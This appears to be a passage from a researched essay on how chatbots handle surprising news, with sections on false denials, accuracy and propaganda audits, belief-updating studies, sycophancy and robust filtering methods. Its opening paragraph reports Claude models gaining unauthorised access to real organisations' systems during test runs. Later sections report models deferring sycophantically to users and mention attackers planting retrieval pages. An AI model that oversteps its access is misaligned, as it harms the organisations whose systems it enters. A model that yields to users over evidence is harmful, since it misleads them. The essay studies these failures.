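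In those experiments, Gemini was right that the scenarios were invented. The danger is that a model might treat real patient records as part of a game. Advance's *My AI agent attacked your company?* describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during test runs because the models trusted the statement that they were in a simulation over evidence that they weren't.

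### How often chatbots get the news wrong

Cases like Karpathy's spread because they are funny, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The study by Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford provides better evidence. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers took articles from six regional services of BBC News and had a language model write 25 multiple-choice questions for each service. Each of six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with search switched on, usually within a day of the articles' publication.

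Four of the six chatbots were right more than 90% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%. GPT-5 reached 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In a one-day check without answer options, scores were 16 to 17 points lower on average. Even so, chatbots that search can take in most of the day's news, including facts that their training data couldn't contain.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. Retrieval failures made up 71.5% of the errors. In 38.8% the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in 32.7% it had answered from a related source that gave different details. Only 8.2% were "inference override", where the chatbot had evidence but replaced it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. This happened in 123 of 12,600 answers, or about 1%. Inference override made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, or about 28 of its 2,100 answers.

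So chatbots rarely rejected evidence they had found. But the test was unlikely to catch the kind of denial seen in the Maduro case. Each prompt stated the current date, search was always on, and every question asked the chatbot to choose among five possible details of an event, with no option to say the event had never happened. A chatbot that took the whole story for satire could still choose the right detail and get full marks, as Gemini apparently did with the Department of War.

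Some retrieval errors occur because a chatbot never finds the true information, rather than because it rejects it. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The chatbots could read Hindi well enough, but search often led them to English pages about the same subject. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, while English-language sources give 10–12%. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), one chatbot never retrieved the Hindi report and answered 10%, the English figure it found on an industry website. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. The test itself may explain part of the gap, since all the searches came from servers in the United States and the Hindi service publishes more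 local stories, which are harder to find.

### Rejecting false premises and true ones

Suzgun and colleagues also tested the opposite error, accepting false details. They changed one detail in real stories from the US and Canada and asked about the altered version. For example, the BBC had reported that nine people killed by an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were six friends and three guides. The question asked who the six *survivors* were, and one answer option described the dead. A chatbot could also answer that it had insufficient information.

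| Chatbot | False premises noticed | Altered questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, and its accuracy was close to the 17% expected from guessing. Claude often noticed the false premise but still chose a wrong option, whereas Grok often found the right facts without noting that the premise was false.

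Gemini 3 Pro, the model that mistook real news for satire, noticed the most false premises and had the highest share of errors from overruling evidence. A general tendency to doubt what it reads could explain all three results. But four chatbots are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers didn't count how often each one challenged a true premise, which would be the most direct measure of the problem.

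The same gap affects tests of propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a July 2026 test in which researchers at NewsGuard, which rates news sites, put 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access. For each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, one question asked neutrally whether the story was true and another assumed that it was. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine, and the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All the chatbots that received this question pointed out the false premise.

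On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the premise at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots left false stories entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

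The chatbots did well at rejecting false stories, but every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that would also deny Maduro's capture could have got a perfect score. The chatbots may well have done more than reject surprising claims, since they could search and some of them discussed where the claims came from. But NPR's results can't show whether chatbots from the second half of 2026 still deny real events. Adding fifteen true stories that sounded just as unlikely would have answered much of that question.

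### What happened when chatbots stopped refusing

NewsGuard's earlier audits show that cautious chatbots repeat fewer false claims but leave more questions unanswered. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of NewsGuard's tests in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero as the chatbots began to search the web for current events. Mistral, however, repeated falsehoods at the same rate, 37%, in both years (Euronews, 2025).

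The share of answers that neither refused nor repeated the falsehood also rose, from 51% to 65%. So falsehoods and acceptable answers replaced the lost refusals in roughly equal numbers. The chatbots' failure rate nearly doubled if only repeated falsehoods count as failures, but it fell from 49% to 35% if refusals count too.

NewsGuard's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 24% of the time, while seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Declining to answer fails to correct a false story, but it also avoids calling a true story false. The audits couldn't measure this benefit because they contained no true stories.

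Search also makes chatbots depend on what is online when a user asks a question. A working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, NPR reports. This is often the case in the first hours after an event. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found 39 major chatbot errors in the first five months of a trial. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving the wrong information.

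### What a wrong verdict does to readers

A false denial matters most if people believe it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna et al., 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which some participants saw ChatGPT's assessments of political headlines and others didn't. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its assessments didn't significantly improve participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact checks written by people did.

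Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure about them.

The second result complicates the case for abstention, because readers may take "I'm not sure" as mild support for a claim, even though it is the honest answer for a chatbot that can't search. Still, doubt is easier to correct than a flat denial, because it gives the reader a reason to look elsewhere. The chatbot also has to express that doubt where readers will easily see it. When NPR tested Meta AI with a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, the chatbot presented it as a report by a French magazine, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

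The denials of Maduro's capture went further than a label because they also gave the user an explanation for the supposed mistake. Columbia Journalism Review warned that such answers could persuade people that somebody has manipulated them. A reader who accepts this will put less trust in the outlets that reported the event, including when they report the next one. The headline experiment didn't measure that effect. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, suggests asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, and told NPR that the second answer is usually better. That should help when the chatbot failed to search the first time, but it may not when the chatbot found the news and took it for fiction.

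## Whether language models change their minds by the right amount

Asking a chatbot the same question twice shows whether its answer changed, but not how far its confidence moved. Suppose a model reads a local news report and, following Bayes' rule exactly, raises the probability of a drug withdrawal from 0.01% to 8%. It will still answer that the drug is probably on sale, as would a model that ignored the report. To tell the two apart, researchers ask for a probability, supply evidence of known strength, ask again, and compare the shift with the one Bayes' rule gives.

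### Too little and too much

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 20%. A source that answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly then tells the model that the claim is true. The prior odds are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the model should raise its probability to 50%.

| Model's second answer | Likelihood ratio implied by the shift | How the model treated the source |
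|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | As worthless |
| 30% | 1.7 | As right 63% of the time |
| 50% | 4 | Correctly |
| 80% | 16 | As two independent sources |

A model that answers 30% has updated too little, and one that answers 80% has updated too much, perhaps because it used the source's accuracy as its answer without accounting for its starting belief.

A small update can also be correct if the model doubts the source's stated accuracy. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that people who suspect a signal may be uninformative should update less than people who trust it fully. If the model thinks there is a 50% chance that the source is tossing a coin, the right answer in the example is 32%. A researcher who assumes that the model believes the stated accuracy would wrongly record that answer as under-updating.

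But some models follow hints from sources they have been told are no better than chance. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Qwen and Gemma models hints on four-option questions and told them how often the source was right. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its hint should have no effect, and a hint from a worse source should make the suggested answer less likely. On average, both models still moved towards the hint.

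Models discount hearsay somewhat. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models everyday conclusions and then one sentence that made each conclusion more or less likely. In 15 set-ups, including one with GPT-6.1 Sol, the models' beliefs moved an average of 16 to 29 percentage points in the right direction. In 13 of them, the shift was 2 to 9 points smaller when the sentence began "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". The data include only the direction in which each sentence should move a belief, so they can't show whether the discount was the right size.

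### The martingale test

Researchers can test updates even when they don't know how strong the evidence is, because a belief today should equal the average of the beliefs one expects to hold after seeing the evidence. Anyone who expects their belief to rise on average should already have raised it. In the example, the source has a 32% chance of saying "true", which would raise belief to 50%, and a 68% chance of saying "false", which would lower it to about 6%. Weighted by those chances, the average is 20%, the starting belief. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

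Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this property to test models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed each model 50 coin tosses, had it continue the sequence, and checked whether its predictions stayed the same on average, as they should, because invented tosses contain no information about the coin. Most models passed when they invented 25 tosses but drifted more often when they invented 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) measured such drift more directly and found that training could greatly reduce it. These results show that the models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but they don't show whether the models give real evidence too much or too little weight.

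He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the test into a measure of *entrenchment*, the tendency to drift towards one's starting view whatever the evidence. They fitted a line through many pairs of starting beliefs and updates:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. It should be zero, because the starting belief shouldn't predict the change. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% might rise to 83% while one that starts at 20% falls to 17%.

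He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, disputed opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. A second model estimated how strongly each step of the reasoning supported a conclusion. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 scores were positive, with averages of 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. A prompt that called for critical thinking barely helped. Higher scores were correlated with less accurate forecasts.

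The models in the experiment by He and colleagues couldn't search for new evidence, so it mostly measured the effect of further reasoning. It shows that models can reason themselves into being more convinced of their first opinion, but not that they would reject a surprising report.

The score can also mislead if the starting beliefs are badly calibrated. Suppose a model is 90% sure of claims that are true only 70% of the time. Good evidence will lower its confidence on average, so its updates will be predictable even if it handles every piece of evidence correctly.

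### Clinging to an answer and overreacting to criticism

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of error in the same model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. The researchers asked Gemma which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then showed it advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy. In half of the tests Gemma could see its own first answer, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx".

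Gemma changed its initial answer 13% of the time when it could see that answer and 33% of the time when it couldn't. Seeing the answer made it about 21 points overconfident, even when the advice it received was blank. In an easy task about even numbers, when the researchers displayed a wrong answer as Gemma's own, it changed that answer 75% of the time, so it wasn't just copying what it saw.

With the first answer hidden, Gemma overreacted to criticism. Opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule required, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. On a question with two options, a model should switch when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma usually switched at much higher levels of confidence:

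| Stated accuracy of the opposing advice | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice that is right 50% of the time on these questions is worthless, yet it usually changed Gemma's answer unless Gemma was more than 77% confident.

The two errors partly cancelled out when Gemma could see its answer and the advice opposed it. Its confidence was then about 9 points too high, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. Someone who measured only final confidence could have mistaken this for fairly good judgement. GPT-4o showed both errors too. If chatbots behave the same way, one that has already denied a real event will be harder to correct than one that reads the news before answering. Starting a new conversation might then help, because the chatbot would no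 longer see its denial.

### Overreaction to experimental results

Real evidence seldom comes with a stated accuracy, so Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, judged updates by what turned out to be true. They gave models hypotheses in biology, such as that a drug makes a gene less active in a type of cancer cell, and then up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time. If a model is right to multiply the odds of some hypotheses by ten after a result, the odds that those hypotheses are true should be ten times the odds for others that started at a similar probability and barely moved.

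Every model overreacted. The worst was a version of Qwen3 that answered without reasoning. When it multiplied the odds by ten, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than that, but worse than a model that Igoe and colleagues had trained for the task. (The next section covers such training.)

Yet Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stated probabilities that were too low on average, so a model can be too sceptical of hypotheses in general and still overreact to each result. Some of that scepticism may have been reasonable, since the researchers had arranged for half of the hypotheses to be true and didn't tell the models this in the main test.

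*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found overreaction, in all five models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Earlier studies had found that models stuck to prior knowledge in some settings and overreacted to data in others, so Akke and colleagues tested which happens in science. The models chose chemical and biological experiments in batches and saw each batch's results before choosing the next. A second model estimated their beliefs from their reasoning. Those beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds. Replacing the names of the chemicals with neutral labels made little difference.

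They also corrected a flaw in the Martingale Score. Suppose a model's belief stays at 50%, but the judge misreads it as 60% the first time. The next reading will probably be closer to 50%, so the belief seems to have fallen. Such errors make a rational model look as if it overreacts. The five models still overreacted after the correction. The same flaw would lower the positive scores of He and colleagues, so their models may have been even more entrenched than reported.

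### How firmly a model holds a belief

Two models can output the same probability but respond differently to the next piece of evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin should put the chance of heads at 50%, and so should someone who has seen 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, the first person should move to 60% and the second only to 51%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how firmly nine open models held to earlier evidence. They gave each model evidence from earlier tosses, added new tosses, and calculated how many new tosses the old evidence counted as. Sixty-four earlier tosses should have counted as 64 new ones, but they counted as 20 to 53, depending on the model, when the prompt listed every toss, and as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. Larger models did no better.

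Suppose 16 of the 64 earlier tosses were heads, and 12 of 16 new tosses are heads. The estimate should rise from 25% to 35%. If the model treats the earlier tosses as only nine tosses, the estimate rises to 57%, and if it treats them as 151, the estimate rises only to about 30%. So the same summary of old evidence could make one model abandon a well-supported belief and another resist a real change. Systems that summarise long conversations to save space run this risk.

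When models wrote out the counts while reasoning, the 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 tosses in either format. But the models also followed the written count when it was wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that the models use the text in front of them each time to work out how much evidence lies behind an answer, rather than storing that amount.

### Open to evidence or just easy to move

Disputed questions often have no correct answer against which to judge a model's shift. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how far arguments moved nine models on such questions, using 107 debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They asked the models neutral questions with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, and with equal numbers for both sides.

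Their open-mindedness score counts only changes that reverse a model's most common position. They multiply the change in that position's share of answers by 3 if the arguments were balanced, by 2 if they were three to one, and by 1 if they were one-sided. They then add the results and scale the total to a maximum of 100. A fall in support from 67% to 14% after three arguments to one adds about 12 points, but a fall from 90% to 55% adds nothing because the position is still the most common. On the ten most divisive questions, scores ranged from 5.7 for Grok 3 mini to 10.6 for Grok 3.

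Although these averages are low, some individual shifts were very large. Llama 3.1 405B always rated the effects of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, negatively when the prompt contained only arguments against it. Adding a single argument in favour reduced this to 6.7% of the time. In eight of the nine models, one opposing argument shifted the answer by more than 50 points on at least one question. Answers also sometimes moved the wrong way. Llama 3.1 8B became 12 points more likely to support banning TikTok when given arguments against a ban.

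Triedman and Shmatikov don't treat a higher score as better, because open-mindedness in this sense also makes a model easier to manipulate. A model persuaded by a good argument gets the same score as one that adopts whatever it reads last.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to separate these by changing who made a claim. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user too readily. After the model gave an answer, either a user or a supposedly reliable source, such as a textbook or an expert, suggested a different one. Half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong.

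Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 would score much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also adopted only 27% of the suggestions from reliable sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Even if every suggestion Opus 5 accepted was correct, it rejected nearly half of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 must have accepted nearly all of the wrong ones.

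Prompts that warned models only against agreeing with the user had a similar effect, making them less likely to follow reliable sources too. In two small open models with billions of parameters, Shapira and colleagues switched off 1,000 that contributed to sycophancy. The models then also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities hardly changed. Telling the models that the user would never see the answer made little difference, which suggests that they were giving the user's claim too much weight as evidence rather than mainly trying to please the user.

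A model that yields less doesn't always reason better. *BASIL* (2025) reports that the harm from sycophancy depends on a model's other errors, and that sycophancy mostly increased error in models that already changed their beliefs too much. If a model changes its beliefs too little, some extra deference could bring the update closer to the right size.

### What stated probabilities leave out

A model may not act on the probabilities it states. Akke and colleagues compared the beliefs in the models' reasoning with those implied by the experiments the models chose, and found a correlation of 0.76. But exploring new options came up in 92% of the models' reasoning, and they still mostly chose experiments close to ones they had already seen. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* that even a model trained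 to imitate Bayes' rule uses its internal beliefs only "to a certain extent" when it makes recommendations.

Rounding is a particular problem for surprising claims. In tests by Igoe and colleagues, models that stated probabilities in words used fewer than 100 different values. Suppose a model treats a drug withdrawal as a 1-in-10,000 event but says "1%", and after a good report it correctly says "8%". The report multiplied the model's odds by about 900, but the odds calculated from its stated numbers rose less than ninefold, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had almost ignored the report.

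None of these experiments varied how surprising a true report was while keeping its reliability fixed. Kumaran and colleagues came closest, because opposing advice is more surprising to a confident model, but they assigned the advice without regard to whether it was true. Igoe and colleagues used real results but made half of the hypotheses true, so few true claims in the test would have had very low priors. Models in laboratory tests are also often told how reliable a source is, whereas a chatbot that finds a report on an unfamiliar website has to estimate this itself.

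### One bias or opposite errors

Models overreact to new evidence in some settings and hold on to old beliefs in others. They tend to overreact when a prompt presents a fresh result or a direct contradiction, and the 2026 tests on scientific data all suggest overreaction. They tend to stick to a view when they can see that they have already stated it, or when they go on reasoning without new information. Updates can also shrink as an interaction gets longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B changed its beliefs about an opponent by roughly the right amount early in a repeated game and by too little later. An earlier study of forecasting questions also reported that models updated too little on real news, according to Jhang, though it didn't directly compare the size of their updates with human forecasters'.

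These opposite errors may have a common cause. If a model judges the strength of evidence mainly from the text in its context, as Li and colleagues argue, it can give too much weight to a visible first answer, a critic's objection or a new result. It could then change its mind too much when a true report appears alone, and too little when the same report follows nine older pages and the model's own denial. The experiments fit this explanation, but they used different models and tasks, and none tested it directly on surprising news.

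## Defences that lose less true information

If a filter deletes a strange input, the system can't recover it when later evidence supports it. The system can instead give the input less weight, set it aside for inspection, look for a second source, or learn to judge such inputs better. These methods save some true information, but several of them also let in more false information.

### Giving an outlier less weight

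Suppose five thermometers in one town read 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30 °C, and the forecast was 12 °C. The ordinary average is 15.2 °C, higher than four of the five readings. A program that deletes every reading more than 5 degrees from the forecast gets an average of 11.5 °C, as if the fifth thermometer didn't exist.

The statistician Peter Huber proposed a compromise in 1964. If *d* is the distance between a reading and the estimate, the reading's loss is

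loss(*d*) = *d*² if |*d*| ≤ *c*

loss(*d*) = 2*c*|*d*| − *c*² if |*d*| > *c*

and the best estimate is the one with the smallest total loss. If the loss were always *d*², the best estimate would be the ordinary average, and a reading would pull harder the further away it was. With Huber's loss, the pull stops growing at distance *c*. If *c* is 2 degrees, the reading of 30 °C pulls no harder than one 2 degrees from the estimate.

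| Readings (°C) | Ordinary average | Average after deletion | Huber estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 30 | 15.2 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| 10, 11, 12, 30, 30 | 18.6 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| 10, 11, 30, 30, 30 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 28.7 |

One or two hot readings barely move the Huber estimate, but it shifts towards them once they are the majority. The deletion rule discards hot readings however many agree, because it compares each one only with the forecast. However, three thermometers with the same fault would also pull the Huber estimate up to 28.7 °C.

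### The storms of December 1999

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) adopted Huber's method on 8 September 2009, as Tavolato and Isaksen (2010) describe in *Huber norm quality control in the IFS*. Each forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather, which the centre's software makes by combining new observations with a short forecast from a few hours earlier. The software used to reject observations that differed from this short forecast by more than about five standard deviations, or roughly 4 to 6 hectopascals (hPa) for air pressure. Near the centre of a violent storm, the short forecast can be wrong by more than that.

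When the storm Martin reached France on 27 December 1999, the old checks rejected most pressure readings near its centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa, although a hand analysis showed that all the French readings were correct. The resulting weather map put the storm too far east. When the researchers reran the case with Huber's method, every station kept at least 16% of its normal weight, and the storm's position on the map moved west to match the readings.

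The gain was smaller for Lothar, which had struck a day earlier. The lowest reading was 962.4 hPa, but the lowest pressure on the map was 978.0 hPa with the old method and 976.9 with the new one. A finer grid lowered this to 974.3. The model was too coarse to represent such a small storm, so accepting the readings solved only part of the problem.

The old method assumed that extreme readings were errors unrelated to the weather. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, checked this against 18 months of data and found the assumption wrong for almost every type of instrument, once they had excluded stations with persistent faults. They therefore relaxed the rejection limit to about 15 standard deviations, which still catches impossible values such as a temperature of zero kelvin. In a test on late 2008, the software rejected 0.19% of land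 pressure readings, down from 0.58%, and 0.77% of wind readings from drifting buoys, down from 4.05%. But the share of buoy winds that kept less than a quarter of their weight rose from 1.56% to 6.63%, as many readings that would once have counted fully or not at all now counted a little.

Over three months, the new method improved forecasts slightly in the northern hemisphere and made no difference in the southern. Most of the benefit came from rare cases. In June 2008, for example, the old checks rejected balloon and aircraft readings over North America that were just outside the limits, and the five-day forecast for Europe failed badly. Including those readings improved the forecast drastically.

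The looser limits also caused a false acceptance. Every hour, an Antarctic station reported a pressure that was wrong by about 18 hPa, probably because its recorded altitude was wrong. The checks rejected nearly all of these readings until one day some narrowly passed. Each had little weight, but together they pulled the estimate towards the error, which made the next readings look more plausible. The estimate was eventually about 9 hPa off. The developers noticed only because they had a second version to compare it with, and they fixed the problem by letting the software correct larger constant errors. A retrieval system that gave each unusual page a small weight would have the same weakness if one website published the same false claim many times.

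ECMWF kept the stricter checks for satellite data, partly because cloud and rain distort some of the measurements. How tolerant a filter should be depends on the errors typical of each kind of source.

### Setting unusual data aside for inspection

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, use algorithms that detect unfamiliar data to decide what to keep. CMS, one of the collider's experiments, can't store everything it records. According to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025), its first filter, or trigger, reduces 40 million events per second to 100,000 and has 3.8 microseconds for each decision. Most of the trigger's rules select patterns that physicists expected, so it could permanently discard evidence of a completely new kind of particle.

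CMS therefore added two programs that look for unusual collisions, described in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026). AXOL1TL examines particles and jets (sprays of particles) that the trigger has already identified, while CICADA examines the raw pattern of energy in the detector. Both use networks trained to compress and reconstruct randomly chosen collisions. These networks reconstruct unfamiliar collisions poorly, so the programs give those collisions high scores, and the trigger saves them.

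In 2024, the two programs selected more than four billion events. The events that no other rule would have kept made up less than 1% of the trigger's total rate. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) estimated that AXOL1TL would improve detection of one exotic Higgs boson decay by 46%.

Nobody has yet found a new particle this way. Physicists still have to search the 2024 collection for patterns that ordinary triggers miss. CMS used five related methods to search data from 2016 to 2018 and found no significant excess. In simulated tests, all five were more sensitive than a general search but less sensitive than one designed for the particular signal. CMS also used one of the methods to rediscover the top quark in real data without specifying what to look for.

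*Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) notes that physicists use anomaly detection both to remove noise and to find possible new physics. An unusual reading may come from new physics or from a faulty detector, and the anomaly score alone doesn't show which. Someone has to inspect each reading, which limits how many can be set aside for inspection. According to Giacalone (2026) in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, an anomaly-detection trigger at ATLAS, one of the collider's experiments, currently passes one event per second at its first stage, though the goal is 500.

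A document filter could hold back suspicious pages in the same way. The screen in the opening example rejected 590 inputs, which a person could check in about 20 hours at two minutes each. Checking them adds no false acceptances if the reviewer makes no mistakes and nothing reaches the model before it has been checked, but it delays true reports.

An easier improvement could be to give a document filter a separate threshold for each subject. One of the five CMS methods similarly sets a different threshold for each mass, since high-mass collisions look anomalous simply because they are rare. Separate thresholds might help a filter such as TrustRAG's first stage, whose losses were far higher for financial text than for medical text.

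### Looking for a second source

Independent confirmation is the most direct way to keep a filter from rejecting surprising but true information. It worked for the French storm readings because they came from stations with separate instruments and supported one another. Huber's method gives such readings more weight as the estimate moves towards them.

How much a second source helps depends largely on how reliably it reports real events. The first report of the drug withdrawal raised belief to about 8%. If the system then checks another local site, which would cover a real withdrawal on the first day only 10% of the time, and finds nothing, belief falls only to 7.5%. If it instead checks the agency's own register, which lists 99% of real withdrawals by then, and the drug isn't listed, belief falls to about 0.09%. If the drug is listed, and wrong listings are very rare, belief rises above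 99.9%. The register can therefore settle the question either way, while the local site can settle it only if it carries the story.

This fails if the agency is slow to update the register. If the update comes the next morning, a missing entry on the first day is not evidence against the report, and a system that treats it as a denial will still reject true information. While the system waits, every patient who asks gets the old answer unless the chatbot mentions the unconfirmed report. Each search also uses resources, so it is worth making only for claims in the uncertain middle range.

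Accepting a surprising claim when a second source confirms it lets in few additional false claims if the sources are independent. But an attacker who has planted one page can plant another, so the second source should be one the attacker can't easily write to.

### Telling a model what it has missed

A developer can easily put the date in the system prompt, but that may not be enough. Gemini received the correct date and still treated it as a future date, and small open models that repeated the year given in their prompt mostly still used verb tenses that implied a different year.

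A better instruction would also give the date the model's training data ends and explain how much the model may have missed since then. Suppose an event that the model would have thought absurd happens about once every two months. A week after the cutoff, there is about an 11% chance that the model has missed one. Fourteen months after, it will have missed about seven on average. The prompt could include these estimates and tell the model that failing to recall a later event isn't evidence that the event didn't happen.

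The model may then have less reason to doubt invented events, so the prompt should also tell it to search, or to say that it can't confirm the claim. Evidence that models would follow such a prompt is mixed. In the *LLMLagBench* test, some models nearly always admitted that they didn't know about later events, but others often guessed. The test measured whether models declined to answer questions, which is easier than responding well to a user who reports startling news.

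### Training a model to resist and to accept

Developers can also change how a model responds to disagreement. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two models argue about trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to later in the conversation, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. They trained one version only on cases where it should resist persuasion, another only on cases where it should accept it, and a third on equal numbers of both. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

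| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correct correction | Adopted misinformation in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 85.8% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% |

On the misinformation test alone, the model that learned to resist looks best, but it rejected 86% of correct corrections. The model given balanced training accepted somewhat more misinformation but did far better on everything else. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly warns that training only against misleading hints can teach a model to distrust everything in its prompt. Its remedy is to add matched examples with correct and irrelevant hints.

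Balanced training may still not help with surprising truths. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether a smaller model with this training would change its answer, using the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers. Relying on plausibility works for trivia, where the more plausible answer is usually right. But a model that switches only to answers it already rates as plausible will reject the news that a familiar drug is no longer safe.

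In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to update their beliefs from evidence. In each round, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated traveller, then saw which one the traveller chose so it could improve its next recommendation. After five rounds, a program that followed Bayes' rule exactly was right 81% of the time, while the untrained Gemma 2 was right 37% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Training on the correct choices raised this to 61%. Training on the Bayesian program's choices raised it to 76%, even though many of them were wrong. They may have helped more because they showed the model sensible guesses when evidence is scarce. The skill also carried over to hotels and online shopping.

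In a follow-up, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the version of Gemma trained on the Bayesian program's choices picked the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When its pick differed, it usually leaned towards the program's second choice. But the training gave the model no practice with unreliable sources or improbable claims, because the travellers never lied and every set of preferences was equally likely at the start. Igoe and colleagues' training on real biology results reduced overreaction and is closer to the problem, but half of its hypotheses were true, so true and false were again equally likely.

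### What doubting documents costs

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, report accuracy separately for true and false documents, which shows whether a more doubtful model also rejects true information. They tried a prompt warning that the document might be wrong and telling the model to use its own judgement. They also trained the small model Llama 3 8B to compare its own knowledge with the document. They had it write arguments for the right and wrong conclusions and trained it to prefer the arguments for the right ones.

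Their tests included mistakes from posts on the discussion site Reddit and questions from FreshQA, some of which are about facts that change over time. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of documents that would have to be false for the method to raise overall accuracy.

| Model, method and questions | Correct with true document, before and after | Correct with false document, before and after | Break-even share of false documents |
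|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, warning, Reddit | 96.0% → 91.5% | 12.5% → 79.0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini, warning, FreshQA | 96.3% → 93.7% | 2.3% → 26.3% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B, training, Reddit | 89.8% → 87.5% | 9.7% → 71.6% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B, training, FreshQA | 91.3% → 70.0% | 2.7% → 29.3% | 44% |

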